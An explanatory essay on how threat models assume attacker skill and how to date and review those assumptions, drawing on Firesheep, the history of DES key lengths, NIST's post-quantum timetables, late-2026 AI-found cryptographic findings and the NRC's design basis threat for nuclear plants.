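# Assumptions about attacker skill in threat models, and how to date and review them

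## What a threat model assumes about the attacker

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how harm would follow. Software engineers write them for their programs, governments for nuclear plants, and AI companies for their own models. Most contain a skill assumption, which is a claim, stated or implied, about how much expertise an attack needs or how many people have it. An assessor who believes that only a few hundred people could carry out an attack will usually call it unlikely, and whoever pays for defences will spend the money elsewhere. If a new tool, such as an AI model, then puts the attack within reach of many thousands, the rating will be wrong until somebody revises it.

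### Firesheep

A browser extension had this effect years before AI models did. On 24 October 2010, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on, at a security conference in San Diego. A person with almost no expertise could install it, join an open wireless network and take over the accounts of people nearby on about two dozen sites, including Facebook, Twitter and Amazon.

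The weakness Firesheep exploited was old. Butler (2010), in *Firesheep*, called it "a widely known problem that has been talked about to death", and a researcher quoted by Krebs on Security (2010) said that people had been discussing it since at least 2003. In 2007, 2008 and 2009, other programmers had published tools that did the same thing. Butler wrote in *Firesheep, a day later* that mostly hackers and other technically minded people used them, and that very little changed after each release. Firesheep had a simpler interface. People downloaded it more than 129,000 times in just over a day, and by 9 December Butler and Gallagher (2010), in *Firesheep*, put the total at 919,997, though download counts don't measure how many attacks took place.

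Most large sites at the time encrypted the page where users typed their passwords and left the rest of the visit unencrypted. Operators usually cited speed and cost. None is on record as saying that few people knew how to exploit the unencrypted traffic, so we can only infer that assumption from their conduct. They left a publicly known weakness in place for years while only specialists could use it, and several acted within months once anybody could.

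GitHub, Dropbox, Slicehost and Pivotal Tracker had all taken steps by mid-November (Butler and Gallagher, *Firesheep, three weeks later*). Facebook took three months to offer encryption of the whole visit, which it announced as an optional setting on 26 January (Rice, 2011, *Building More Secure Applications for Users*). Twitter added its own option on 15 March (Twitter, 2011) and switched it on for everyone on 13 February 2012, according to *Twitter Enables HTTPS for All Users* (Rashid, 2012). Facebook's users waited until the summer of 2013 for the same change. Only about 35% of them had chosen the setting before the company began moving everyone over, according to Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013).

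Facebook's engineers calculated that setting up a secure connection from scratch could add 600 milliseconds for a user in Jakarta, and they built new infrastructure to avoid that delay. Companies also had reasons besides Firesheep to adopt encryption. Gmail already encrypted everything, and Hotmail had announced its upgrade before Firesheep appeared, as The Register (2010) noted. Facebook reportedly also used its new HTTPS option in responding to a government crackdown in Tunisia, according to eWEEK's *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security*. Firesheep both made the attack easy and brought it enormous publicity, and the sequence of events doesn't show which influenced the companies more.

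### Skill, and what people confuse with it

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the tools and knowledge that an assessor assumes the attacker has without that model. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual way to measure uplift, a controlled trial that compares people who have the model with people who have search engines or other existing resources.

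The same comparison works for Firesheep, although it was not an AI model. Firesheep gave a great deal of help to an ordinary laptop owner but almost none to a hacker who already had one of the 2007 tools. By December 2010 the baseline had changed because anybody could download Firesheep. A rival tool with the same function would then have given even a beginner close to zero uplift, yet users of the unprotected sites were no safer. A finding of "no significant uplift" should therefore be reported with its baseline and the date of that baseline.

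An attacker's skill matters, but so do money, time, access and intent. An attacker with money can hire skilled people, and one with time can make up for some lack of skill. Access can replace skill almost entirely, as with an employee who already has the password. Firesheep was free, took minutes and required no skill, but its user still had to be on the same network as the victim and want to do harm. Most people who could have misused it presumably had no wish to.

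A tool can also let people carry out attacks they lack the skill to devise. Butler had to understand the weakness to write his program, but people who downloaded it could use it without that understanding. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, makes a related point about state hackers in its study of protecting AI models from theft. Governments develop a capability once and use it many times, so the full cost of developing it is a poor guide to what their next attack will cost.

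### Where the assumption goes unstated

In its simplest form, an assumption about attacker skill is a word in a scenario. An assessor writes that a "sophisticated actor" could carry out the attack, and each reader decides who that is. The phrase includes no date or estimate of how many actors qualify. It may have meant a few intelligence agencies when the assessor chose it and a few thousand criminals by the time somebody relies on it. AI developers' safety thresholds use similar words, such as "low-skilled" and "moderately skilled". The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to state the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires, and how capable they assume different attackers are.

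A likelihood score can bury the assumption more deeply. A widely available method for producing one is NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US standards agency wrote for federal information systems and which other organisations may use freely. It includes a sample scale of adversary capability:

| Level | Score out of 100 | Score out of 10 | The adversary has |
|---|---|---|---|
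| Very high | 96–100 | 10 | Very sophisticated expertise and ample resources; can create opportunities for multiple successful, continuous, coordinated attacks |
| High | 80–95 | 8 | Sophisticated expertise, with significant resources and opportunities for multiple successful coordinated attacks |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 | Moderate resources, expertise and opportunities for multiple successful attacks |
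| Low | 5–20 | 2 | Limited resources, expertise and opportunities for a successful attack |
| Very low | 0–4 | 0 | Very limited resources, expertise and opportunities for a successful attack |

NIST scores intent and targeting on separate scales, but here it joins expertise to resources and opportunity, as if the three rose together. A teenager with no money and an expert's tool fits none of the rows well. (Some schemes for vehicles give expertise its own column of points.)

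Assessors then estimate likelihood in three steps. First, they use capability, intent and targeting to estimate the chance that an adversary will attempt an attack. Second, they estimate the chance that an attempt would do harm. Third, they combine the two estimates using a rule they choose, which NIST asks them to state. The skill assumption affects the first step, because NIST's guidance is to expect no attempt if an attack needs more capability than adversaries have and the adversaries know this.

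Suppose a website's operators had made this assessment in September 2010 and scored the chance of an attempt at 2 out of 10 and the chance of harm at 10. NIST permits several rules for combining the scores. Taking the lower number gives 2, an equally weighted average gives 6, and taking the higher number gives 10. If the chance of an attempt rose to 8 a month later, the first rule would give 8, even though the website hadn't changed. NIST asks for a written rationale beside each score, but a manager who sees only the final 2 cannot tell whether it reflects strong defenses or a low chance of an attempt.

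The assumption can also sit inside a safeguard, when engineers build it to stop one kind of attacker and no stronger one. RAND's study sets this out unusually clearly. It sorts hacking operations into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5:

| Level | RAND's title | Operations included |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Many hobbyist hackers; more experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
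| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | Many individual professionals; capable groups when an attack is untargeted or a low priority |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Many world-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies; operations the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
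| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states |

Each OC level's definition limits the attacker's people, time and money. An OC2 operation is at most comparable to one broadly capable person working for several weeks with up to $10,000. An OC3 operation is at most comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. An OC5 operation is at most comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

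RAND acknowledges that it simplifies by combining funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into a single scale. The simplification shows at OC3, which groups criminal gangs with insiders who have much less expertise and money but can already reach sensitive material. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

It also warns that each title is only an intuitive example, and that the definition overrides it. A definition such as "an operation comparable to ten experienced professionals" can remain usable as tools improve, but the list of who can mount such an operation, which contains the skill assumption, may go out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the 2024 definitions and reports new expert ratings of the attacks for a different target, the know-how behind AI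 models.

RAND matches each attacker level to a security level, so a system at security level 3 can likely stop OC3. To decide which countermeasures belong in each level, the researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model and worked with experts to rate how feasible each was for each attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A countermeasure generally goes into the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the attack it counters, though expert advice and the need for overlapping defences also shaped the lists. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that builds only to level 3 can therefore leave out the defences specific to those eight. If a new tool then brings one of them within a criminal gang's reach, the company has a gap in its defences even if its own systems haven't changed. RAND describes the scores as estimates of current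 feasibility, some of which might change substantially.

### Keeping an assessment current

NIST treats upkeep as a full step of risk assessment. It tells organisations to monitor the factors their assessment depends on, including the capabilities and intent of adversaries. After a significant change, they can revisit the purpose, scope and assumptions and decide whether to repeat the whole assessment. After smaller changes, they update only the affected parts. NIST also notes that an assessment's usefulness depends partly on how well decision makers can determine whether its assumptions still apply.

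NIST's advice is sound but leaves a large gap, because each organisation must decide for itself how often to update, under what circumstances, and what counts as a significant change. An organisation that never decides has no set point at which it must review its threat model. The Frontier Model Forum likewise calls for organisations to update their threat models continuously, including the key assumptions, as they receive new threat intelligence, test results and incident reports.

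James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a more exact procedure, assumption-based planning, for the US Army and published it in 1993. A planner starts with an existing plan and looks for the assumptions it rests on, including those nobody wrote down. A plan rests on an assumption if it would have to change significantly were the assumption false. For a website in 2009, a planner could have traced the belief that encrypting the login page was enough to the assumption that few people could exploit the rest.

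The planner next looks for plausible events that could break these assumptions within the planning period. An assumption that will probably fail in thirty years may be safe in a three-year plan. Few people could exploit the website's weakness in 2009, but programmers were already publishing tools to do so, so it was easy to imagine the assumption failing within three years.

For each vulnerable assumption, the planner then names signposts, which are events or measurements that would show the assumption was failing. A free tool that needs no technical knowledge would have been one signpost, and a download count far larger than the number of hackers would have been another. Dewar's method then adds actions that help keep an assumption true and preparations in case it fails. Its weakness is that a planner can only watch for failures that somebody has thought of.

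A date stamp is a way of attaching this kind of information to a single assumption. It is not a standard term in risk assessment. It means a record with four parts, which the website might have filled in like this:

| Part | What it records | A possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| As-of date | When somebody judged the assumption true | May 2009 |
| Evidence | What the judgement rested on | Mostly technically skilled people use the published tools |
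| Review date | When somebody must check it again regardless of events | May 2010 |
| Trigger | An event or measurement, named in advance, that requires an earlier check | A free tool that a beginner can use |

A signpost shows planners that an assumption is weakening, whereas a trigger requires them to redo the assessment. Published documents often supply only one of the parts needed to date and review an assumption, such as an as-of date. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, marks its table of company thresholds as accurate as of January 2026.

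The review date and the trigger can each catch a change that the other misses. An annual check in May 2010, five months before Firesheep was released, would have found the website's assumption still valid, and the next check would have come seven months after the release. The trigger would have required a new assessment on the day of release, but only if somebody at the company was watching for it.

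## Encryption key lengths: an attacker estimate with an expiry date

In 1977 the US government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which scrambles data with a secret 56-bit key. The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, promised to check every five years whether the standard was still adequate. DES became the world's most widely used encryption method, particularly in finance.

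Someone who intercepts a message but lacks the key can try each possible key until one works. DES has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and a searcher must try half of them on average. Each extra bit doubles the number. The search takes engineering but no new mathematics, so a designer can choose a key length by estimating how much computing an attacker could afford.

### Diffie and Hellman's machine

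In August 1976 the Bureau put that question to 20 outside experts. One of them, Whitfield Diffie of Stanford University, brought a design he had worked out with his colleague Martin Hellman. It used a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, so it could try all 72 quadrillion keys in 20 hours and would find the right one in 10 on average. Diffie and Hellman estimated that the machine would cost $20 million and that each key recovered would cost about $5,000. They expected cheaper computing to cut the cost per key to perhaps $50 within ten years.

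Meissner's (1976) *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* records that others at the workshop thought this far too optimistic. They concluded that a machine able to search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. They estimated that a million-chip machine would cost $72 million and have a 10–20% chance of success. Diffie also raised the possibility that somebody might build a powerful enough computer for a legitimate purpose and somebody else might divert it to breaking codes. He thought this unlikely within ten years but quite possible within 25.

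Diffie and Hellman published their estimate in 1977 and argued for a key of 128 to 256 bits. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short official history, the Bureau replied that DES was adequate against any practical attack for its expected life of 15 years, and pointed to the five-yearly reviews. The critics answered that some data would stay sensitive for more than five years, and that DES would be very hard to change once many people used it.

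### What the reviews decided

Each review had to end with a decision to affirm, revise or withdraw the standard, as a NIST bulletin of 1995 explained. The Federal Register (1999), the US government's official journal, lists the first three:

| Review | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Reaffirmed |
| 1987 | Reaffirmed and reissued with minor editorial changes |
| 1993 | Reaffirmed, and extended to cover software as well as hardware |
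| Due December 1998 | NIST proposed a revised standard that provided for Triple DES |

The price of an attack fell a long way between the first decision and the third. In 1993 Michael Wiener described a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average, at a twentieth of Diffie and Hellman's price and in about a third of their time. He used only mature technology in the design so that he didn't have to guess about future chips (Wiener, 1994, *Efficient DES Key Search*). NIST still reaffirmed DES in 1993 for another five years. The reviewers had to judge whether DES was "adequate", a word as vague as "sophisticated", and they could not judge that from a falling price until somebody said which attackers DES was supposed to stop.

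In 1997 a large network of computers found a DES key in about five months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then built a dedicated machine in less than a year for under $250,000. NIST's history puts the cost at about $130,000, possibly for the hardware alone. The machine found its first key on 15 July 1998, according to O'Reilly (1998), the publisher of a book about the project.

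The search took 56 hours at more than 88 billion keys a second. It covered only about a quarter of the possible keys, so EFF was somewhat lucky. NIST put the machine's average search time at 4.5 days. In January 1999, the machine and a worldwide network of computers together found another key in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

Who built the machine mattered as much as how fast it was. Officials and critics had argued for twenty years about what a government or a large company could afford. John Gilmore, who led the project, said that if a civil liberties group could build the machine, "practically anyone else can too" (O'Reilly). He thought a teenager might manage it within five years.

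NIST (1999) responded with Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys. The original developers had known since the 1970s that this would work, and existing equipment could be adapted to it fairly easily. NIST withdrew DES in 2005, 28 years after issuing it. Diffie (1998) had written that "cryptosystems have nine lives" and expected DES to end slowly, since people had invested too much in DES equipment to give it up because of an argument.

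### Turning budgets into bits

Two and a half years before EFF's machine, seven cryptographers and computer scientists stated their assumptions about attackers more openly than any of the official reviews did. Their paper, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), lists attackers by budget, works out what each could buy in late 1995, and gives the key length needed to keep each one out. A buyer can program the off-the-shelf chips in its table for a particular task.

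| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker using spare computer time | Tiny | Infeasible | 45 |
| Hacker with one off-the-shelf chip | $400 | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days with off-the-shelf chips, 3 hours with custom chips | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | 13 hours with off-the-shelf chips, 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 |
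| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds with custom chips | 75 |

The last row led to the 75-bit minimum that Blaze and colleagues set for that year. A 75-bit key is 19 bits longer than a DES key, so a search takes 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, times as long. The intelligence agency would need roughly 70 days instead of 12 seconds, and the big company would need 6 years instead of 6 minutes. The agency's cost per key would rise from $38 to about $19 million. Blaze and colleagues considered that enough protection for nearly any commercial secret, since the agency could recover only about five keys a year.

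A 75-bit key would not stay adequate, because computers keep getting cheaper. The paper assumes that the computing power available for a given sum doubles every 18 months, and each doubling requires one more bit of key to keep the same protection. Twenty years allow 13.3 doublings, which the paper rounds up to 14 bits. Adding 14 to 75 gives 89 bits, and the paper recommends at least 90.

They also ran the calculation backwards, subtracting 14 bits from the 1995 minimum to get 61 bits for 1975, when the Bureau first published the DES design. DES had a 56-bit key, so by this standard it was five bits too short, or a factor of 32 too weak, from the start.

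EFF's machine offers a rough check on the table. Blaze and colleagues estimated that $300,000 of custom chips would find a DES key in 3 hours on average. EFF spent a little less and needed 4.5 days, 36 times as long. The two budgets may not cover the same costs, and EFF wasn't trying to build the fastest machine possible. But even if the estimate was wrong by a factor of 36, that equals only about five bits of key length. Longer keys need very little extra computing, so cryptographers can choose to overestimate the attacker.

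The table does contain a small assumption about skill and organisation. Blaze and colleagues thought custom chips were available only to "serious, well-funded operations". Their examples were companies, criminal enterprises and intelligence agencies, and didn't include a campaign group.

### End dates for key strengths

NIST now writes this kind of estimate into its rules. It rates algorithms by security strength, the number of bits of work that the best known attack requires. For an ideal cipher, this equals the key length. Public-key methods, which let strangers agree on a secret key or check each other's signatures, need much longer keys because there are known attacks faster than trying every key. Slides by Regenscheid (2026), a NIST official, rate a 3,072-bit key for RSA, one of the two main public-key families, at only 128 bits of strength. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other family,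 reaches the same strength with a 256-bit key.

SP 800-57, NIST's general guide to managing keys, says how long each security strength is acceptable to use. A companion, SP 800-131A, sets the approval status of particular algorithms and key lengths. The 2019 version of SP 800-131A was still in force in mid-2026, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting. A draft revision from October 2024 would raise the minimum strength from 112 bits to 128.

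A third document, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), deals with an attacker who has a large quantum computer. Such a machine could break both public-key families, and longer keys would help much less than they do against an ordinary computer. Nobody has built one, but an attacker can store encrypted data today and wait for one. NIST therefore published replacement standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, in August 2024, and this draft timetable for moving to them that November.

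The draft still distinguished between key lengths. Its table for digital signatures, which NAESB, a North American energy standards body, has reproduced, lists 112-bit versions as "deprecated" after 2030, meaning that users may continue at their own risk, but not versions with 128 bits or more. NIST would disallow both after 2035. The final plan, which Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) published on 27 October 2026, keeps the 2035 date but deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. The most sensitive federal systems must change their methods of agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and their signatures by the end of 2031, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

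These dates depend on the defenders as well as the attacker. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years. NIST therefore had to start long before anybody could say when a quantum computer would arrive. Federal auditors reported in October 2026 that none of the 24 agencies they examined had fully addressed three basic preparatory practices.

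### When a new method appears

An end date based on computing costs assumes that attackers will keep using the same method on better machines. Blaze et al. assumed that no shortcut existed, but warned that cryptographers regard this as "a rash assumption". They added that many of their colleagues would use keys at least twice as long as needed to resist a brute-force search.

Suppose somebody had discovered in 1996 how to attack a 90-bit cipher with a millionth of the work. A million is about 2²⁰, so the cipher's strength would have fallen to 70 bits, below their minimum for that year. At 18 months per bit, the discovery would have removed thirty years of expected protection at once, and nobody could have predicted the loss from chip prices.

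Researchers studied DES for a quarter of a century and found it remarkably resistant to shortcuts, including some that nobody outside government and IBM knew about in the 1970s. It failed because machines got faster, as its critics had predicted.

People trust a cipher mostly because of that record of failed attacks, since no test can establish that a shortcut doesn't exist. Relying on the record also means making an assumption about attackers' skill, because it covers only attempts by people who were able to make them. According to NIST's history, there were very few cryptographers outside military and intelligence organisations when DES appeared. By 2026 there were many more, and people had also begun using AI models to look for weaknesses.

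### November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results on lattices, the structures behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude models had found the results. The main result is a method that a quantum computer could use to solve certain sufficiently large lattice problems faster than anyone had thought possible.

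Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts. The panel examined two lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and found that the new attack needs vastly more computation to break them than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The speed-up appears when each component of the lattice grows, but the standards gain strength by adding more components of a fixed size.

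So the standards were as hard to break in practice on 1 December as in October, but the forecast had changed. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) warns that the attack will probably improve soon, and that nobody yet knows whether the improvements will matter for real systems. Anthropic said that the results lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

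The panel still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which engineers can replace an algorithm quickly. These precautions don't require predicting when a particular algorithm will fail.

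Finally, the panel asked AI companies to disclose which systems they had tried to break, which ones they had failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each. These disclosures would help date an assumption about attacker skill, because "nobody has broken this" is much stronger evidence when it comes with a record of who tried, with what tools, and when.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said AI companies had told them of separate findings "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

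Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new cryptography several years from now, but have brought that forward to the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods, and neither they nor the government has named the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are or who else could find them.

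In its own statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to aggressively accelerate their move to those standards, and called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate how long the older methods would remain adequate. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the agency also promised a revised and more aggressive timetable. Soghoian notes that NIST's confidence seems to concern only the published lattice work, though the companies' later statement also covers the unpublished findings.

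The timetable that NIST intends to replace was 37 days old. It had taken two years to prepare, and its dates ran to 2035. A review every five years, like the one for DES, would have left those dates unchanged until 2031. NIST acted early because companies told the government about weaknesses their models had found, and it could not have done so if the first people to find them had kept quiet.

### Why skill is harder to date

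Key length is close to the best case for dating an assumption about attackers, because the price of computing has fallen fairly steadily for decades and a designer can cover a large error with a few more bits. Even so, Lenstra and Verheul (1999), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, considered it virtually impossible to set a safety margin by working out who the attackers were and how powerful they might be. They assumed instead that DES had been secure enough for commercial use until 1982, and projected forward from there. They chose 1982 as their baseline because the National Bureau of Standards had issued DES in 1977 and promised a review within five years.

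An assessor who wrote in 1995 that few people could carry out an attack had no equivalent of the 18-month rule for working out when the claim would expire. Chip makers publish prices, but nobody kept a yearly count of the people who could find a flaw in a cipher, or a record of what hiring one would cost. Researchers now use test scores to measure how quickly AI models are improving at hacking, which provides a trend for one kind of skill. However, NIST couldn't have used that trend in October to predict which algorithm a model was about to weaken.

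## Nuclear plants: an official description of the attacker

Nobody keeps a count of the people who could successfully attack a nuclear power plant, so regulators decide what kind of attacker plants must prepare for. Their description of the attack that every plant must be able to withstand is called the design basis threat. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes it. Plant owners pay for the guards, barriers and alarms, and the NRC tests these defenses with mock attacks.

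This approach removes the likelihood score. The NRC has already decided which skills to assume, so an owner can't justify a weakly guarded gate by arguing that few people have the skills for an armed assault.

### The attacker in the regulations

The public version is a section of the federal regulations, 10 CFR 73.1, which eCFR's *Purpose and scope* reproduces as it stood in July 2026. For sabotage of a reactor, it covers:

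| Element | What a plant must prepare for |
|---|---|
| People | Well-trained, dedicated attackers with military skills who are willing to kill or die and know which equipment to target |
| Organisation | One group or several, through one entry point or many |
| Inside help | A knowledgeable insider who supplies information, disables alarms or joins the violence |
| Equipment | Hand-held automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents |
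| Vehicles | Transport by land or water, and vehicle bombs on either |
| Computers | "A cyber attack" |

The public rule doesn't state how many attackers there are or how large the bombs might be. The NRC put those details in orders that it sent to plant owners in April 2003, and it withholds them from the public as "safeguards information". The current rule also omits the word "several", which an earlier version used for the number of attackers, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

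The entry on cyber attack does not describe the attacker, who could therefore be anyone from OC1 to OC5 on RAND's scale. The NRC narrowed this slightly in June 2026, when *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a set of proposed rule changes, described the design basis threat as focused on "non-state actors".

A design basis threat depends on judgements about what terrorists can do and how much of it a company should have to stop, so it is not the worst attack imaginable. Since 1967 a separate regulation has excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials told GAO that the original concern was a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The NRC did not use this provision to exclude al-Qaeda in 2003, but it did reason that a private security force cannot be expected to stop some attacks, including those from the air.

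### How the NRC keeps it current

The NRC first issued a design basis threat in the late 1970s. Its threat assessment staff read intelligence reports and normally report to the commissioners twice a year. In 1999 they began developing a more consistent way to decide which attacker capabilities to recommend, and GAO described it in its review.

The staff first discard capabilities that are already in the design basis threat and those that a foreign army is more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining capability, they consider what kind of group has used it, how often, against what kind of target, and whether in a stable country or a civil war. They also consider whether terrorists could obtain it on the open or black market. The commissioners then vote on the staff's recommendations.

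Most of this evidence comes from past attacks, few of which resembled an assault on an American nuclear plant. The staff based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells, and rejected a larger number partly because the authorities would be more likely to detect a bigger group beforehand. They left out infiltration by air because terrorists had rarely used it against a fixed site. This method gives the staff a reason for each entry, but it tends to miss capabilities that nobody has used yet.

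The International Atomic Energy Agency advises governments to review a design basis threat periodically, and sooner if events call for it. By 2006, the US NRC had revised its design basis threat twice in about 25 years, both times after such events. It added vehicle bombs after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, and made the second revision in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The twice-yearly reports stopped after those attacks while the staff worked on the revision, and resumed in October 2003.

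The NRC ordered extra security measures in February 2002 and issued the new design basis threat on 29 April 2003, 19 months after the attacks. Plants had until 29 October 2004 to put their new defences in place. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, told GAO that security improvements since the attacks had cost more than $1.2 billion.

The public text took longer to change. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to rewrite it and consider 12 factors, including cyber threats and attacks by "multiple coordinated teams of a large number of individuals". The NRC's proposed changes included attacks from several directions and vehicle bombs combined with other assaults (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The final version, NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), appeared on 19 March. It covered cyber attack, whose inclusion the NRC's chairman, Dale Klein, had "fully" supported in *Chairman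 Klein's Comments on SECY-06-0219*. It did not cover attack from the air (World Nuclear News, *NRC updates terrorism regulations*).

Some of these additions were new only to the public. The secret version had included suicidal attackers and waterborne assaults since 2003. Anyone who judged the NRC's assumptions by the public rule would have been up to four years behind.

### What changed after the industry commented

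GAO examined how the NRC arrived at the 2003 design basis threat. It compared the draft that the staff showed to the industry and other agencies in January 2003, the staff's recommendations that April, and the commissioners' final decision. It also interviewed three of the four commissioners who had voted. It found the process "generally logical and well defined", but the described attacker had become weaker in several respects between the draft and the final decision.

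| Element | Staff recommendation after industry comments | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | An increase, within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Larger than before, but cut from the draft to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | A longer list than before, without several that the industry opposed | Removed two more |
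| Violent insider | Kept, despite the industry's objections | Kept, but allowed plants to reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring employees |
| Weight each attacker carries | A maximum based on the need to move quickly | Lowered |

The industry's objections were partly about terrorists and partly about money. It argued that a bomb as large as the one in the draft was improbable, and that some sites lacked the land to keep one far enough away. It estimated that defending against one weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It put the cost of defending against a violent insider at $2 million to $8 million for equipment and $5 million a year for staff.

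The NRC staff said they made the changes mainly because terrorists had rarely used the weapons or the larger bomb, though they also considered it unreasonable to include a bomb of that size. GAO did not establish that industry pressure had caused the changes. It was concerned that the same people had assessed the intelligence and collected the industry's comments, and had then made changes the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed". This made it look as though the NRC had chosen threats according to what plants could afford to stop.

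The commissioners removed the two weapons even though their staff had strong intelligence to support including them, and the memorandum recording the decision gave no reason. In his written comments, one commissioner called the weapons characteristic of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that their use had become more likely but wanted to know whether a private force could reasonably defend against them. A third supported including one of them because he thought the defence was affordable.

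GAO accepted that commissioners should consider what is reasonable to ask of a private company. It recommended that they write down the factors they use and the weight they give each, and that an office other than the threat assessment staff deal with the industry.

The NRC neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. Luis Reyes, its executive director for operations, replied that the commission "rejects any implication of arbitrariness" and that detailed criteria could restrict its judgement. He considered the voting records and related memoranda a sufficient explanation. He wrote that the NRC had consulted the industry while still assessing the threat because it wanted to improve security quickly after September 2001, and that it had since returned to its usual practice of drafting changes before asking for comments. GAO answered that the voting records showed commissioners applying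 different criteria, and that a separate office would still be better.

The Department of Energy sets a design basis threat for its own nuclear sites, which allows a partial comparison. It used similar intelligence to estimate the number of attackers, but its threat for radiological sabotage included weapons that the NRC had left out. The difference shows that the intelligence alone didn't determine which weapons were included. It doesn't prove that cost influenced the NRC, because the two agencies could have interpreted the intelligence differently.

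A regulator may leave a weapon off the list because it thinks terrorists are unlikely to use it, or because it thinks plants shouldn't have to pay to stop it. The first reason needs review when the weapon becomes common. The second may be justified, but it needs review when the defence becomes cheaper or the government declines to provide it. If the record shows only that the weapon isn't on the list, a later reviewer won't know which change to watch for.

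### Testing plants against the description

The design basis threat specifies the attacker's numbers, weapons and tactics, so the NRC can test a plant's security with a mock attack. It couldn't do this if the attacker were described only as a "sophisticated actor". In the mock attack, a trained team matching the description tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation.

The NRC has run these exercises since 1991, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longstanding critic of the NRC, reports that by 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 had failed, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the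 industry then pressed the NRC to end the programme, and that the NRC did so that summer but restored it when staff objections reached the press. In 2005 Congress required a test of every plant at least once every three years. Lyman puts the recent failure rate at 5–10% a year.

At one plant where GAO observed the exercises, attackers got inside the protected area in all three and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. The owner told GAO that it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant passed a second inspection.

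The exercises were also artificial in some ways. Plants knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and the attacks usually began soon after the agreed period opened. At one site, an employee's gestures during a safety check may have revealed the targets.

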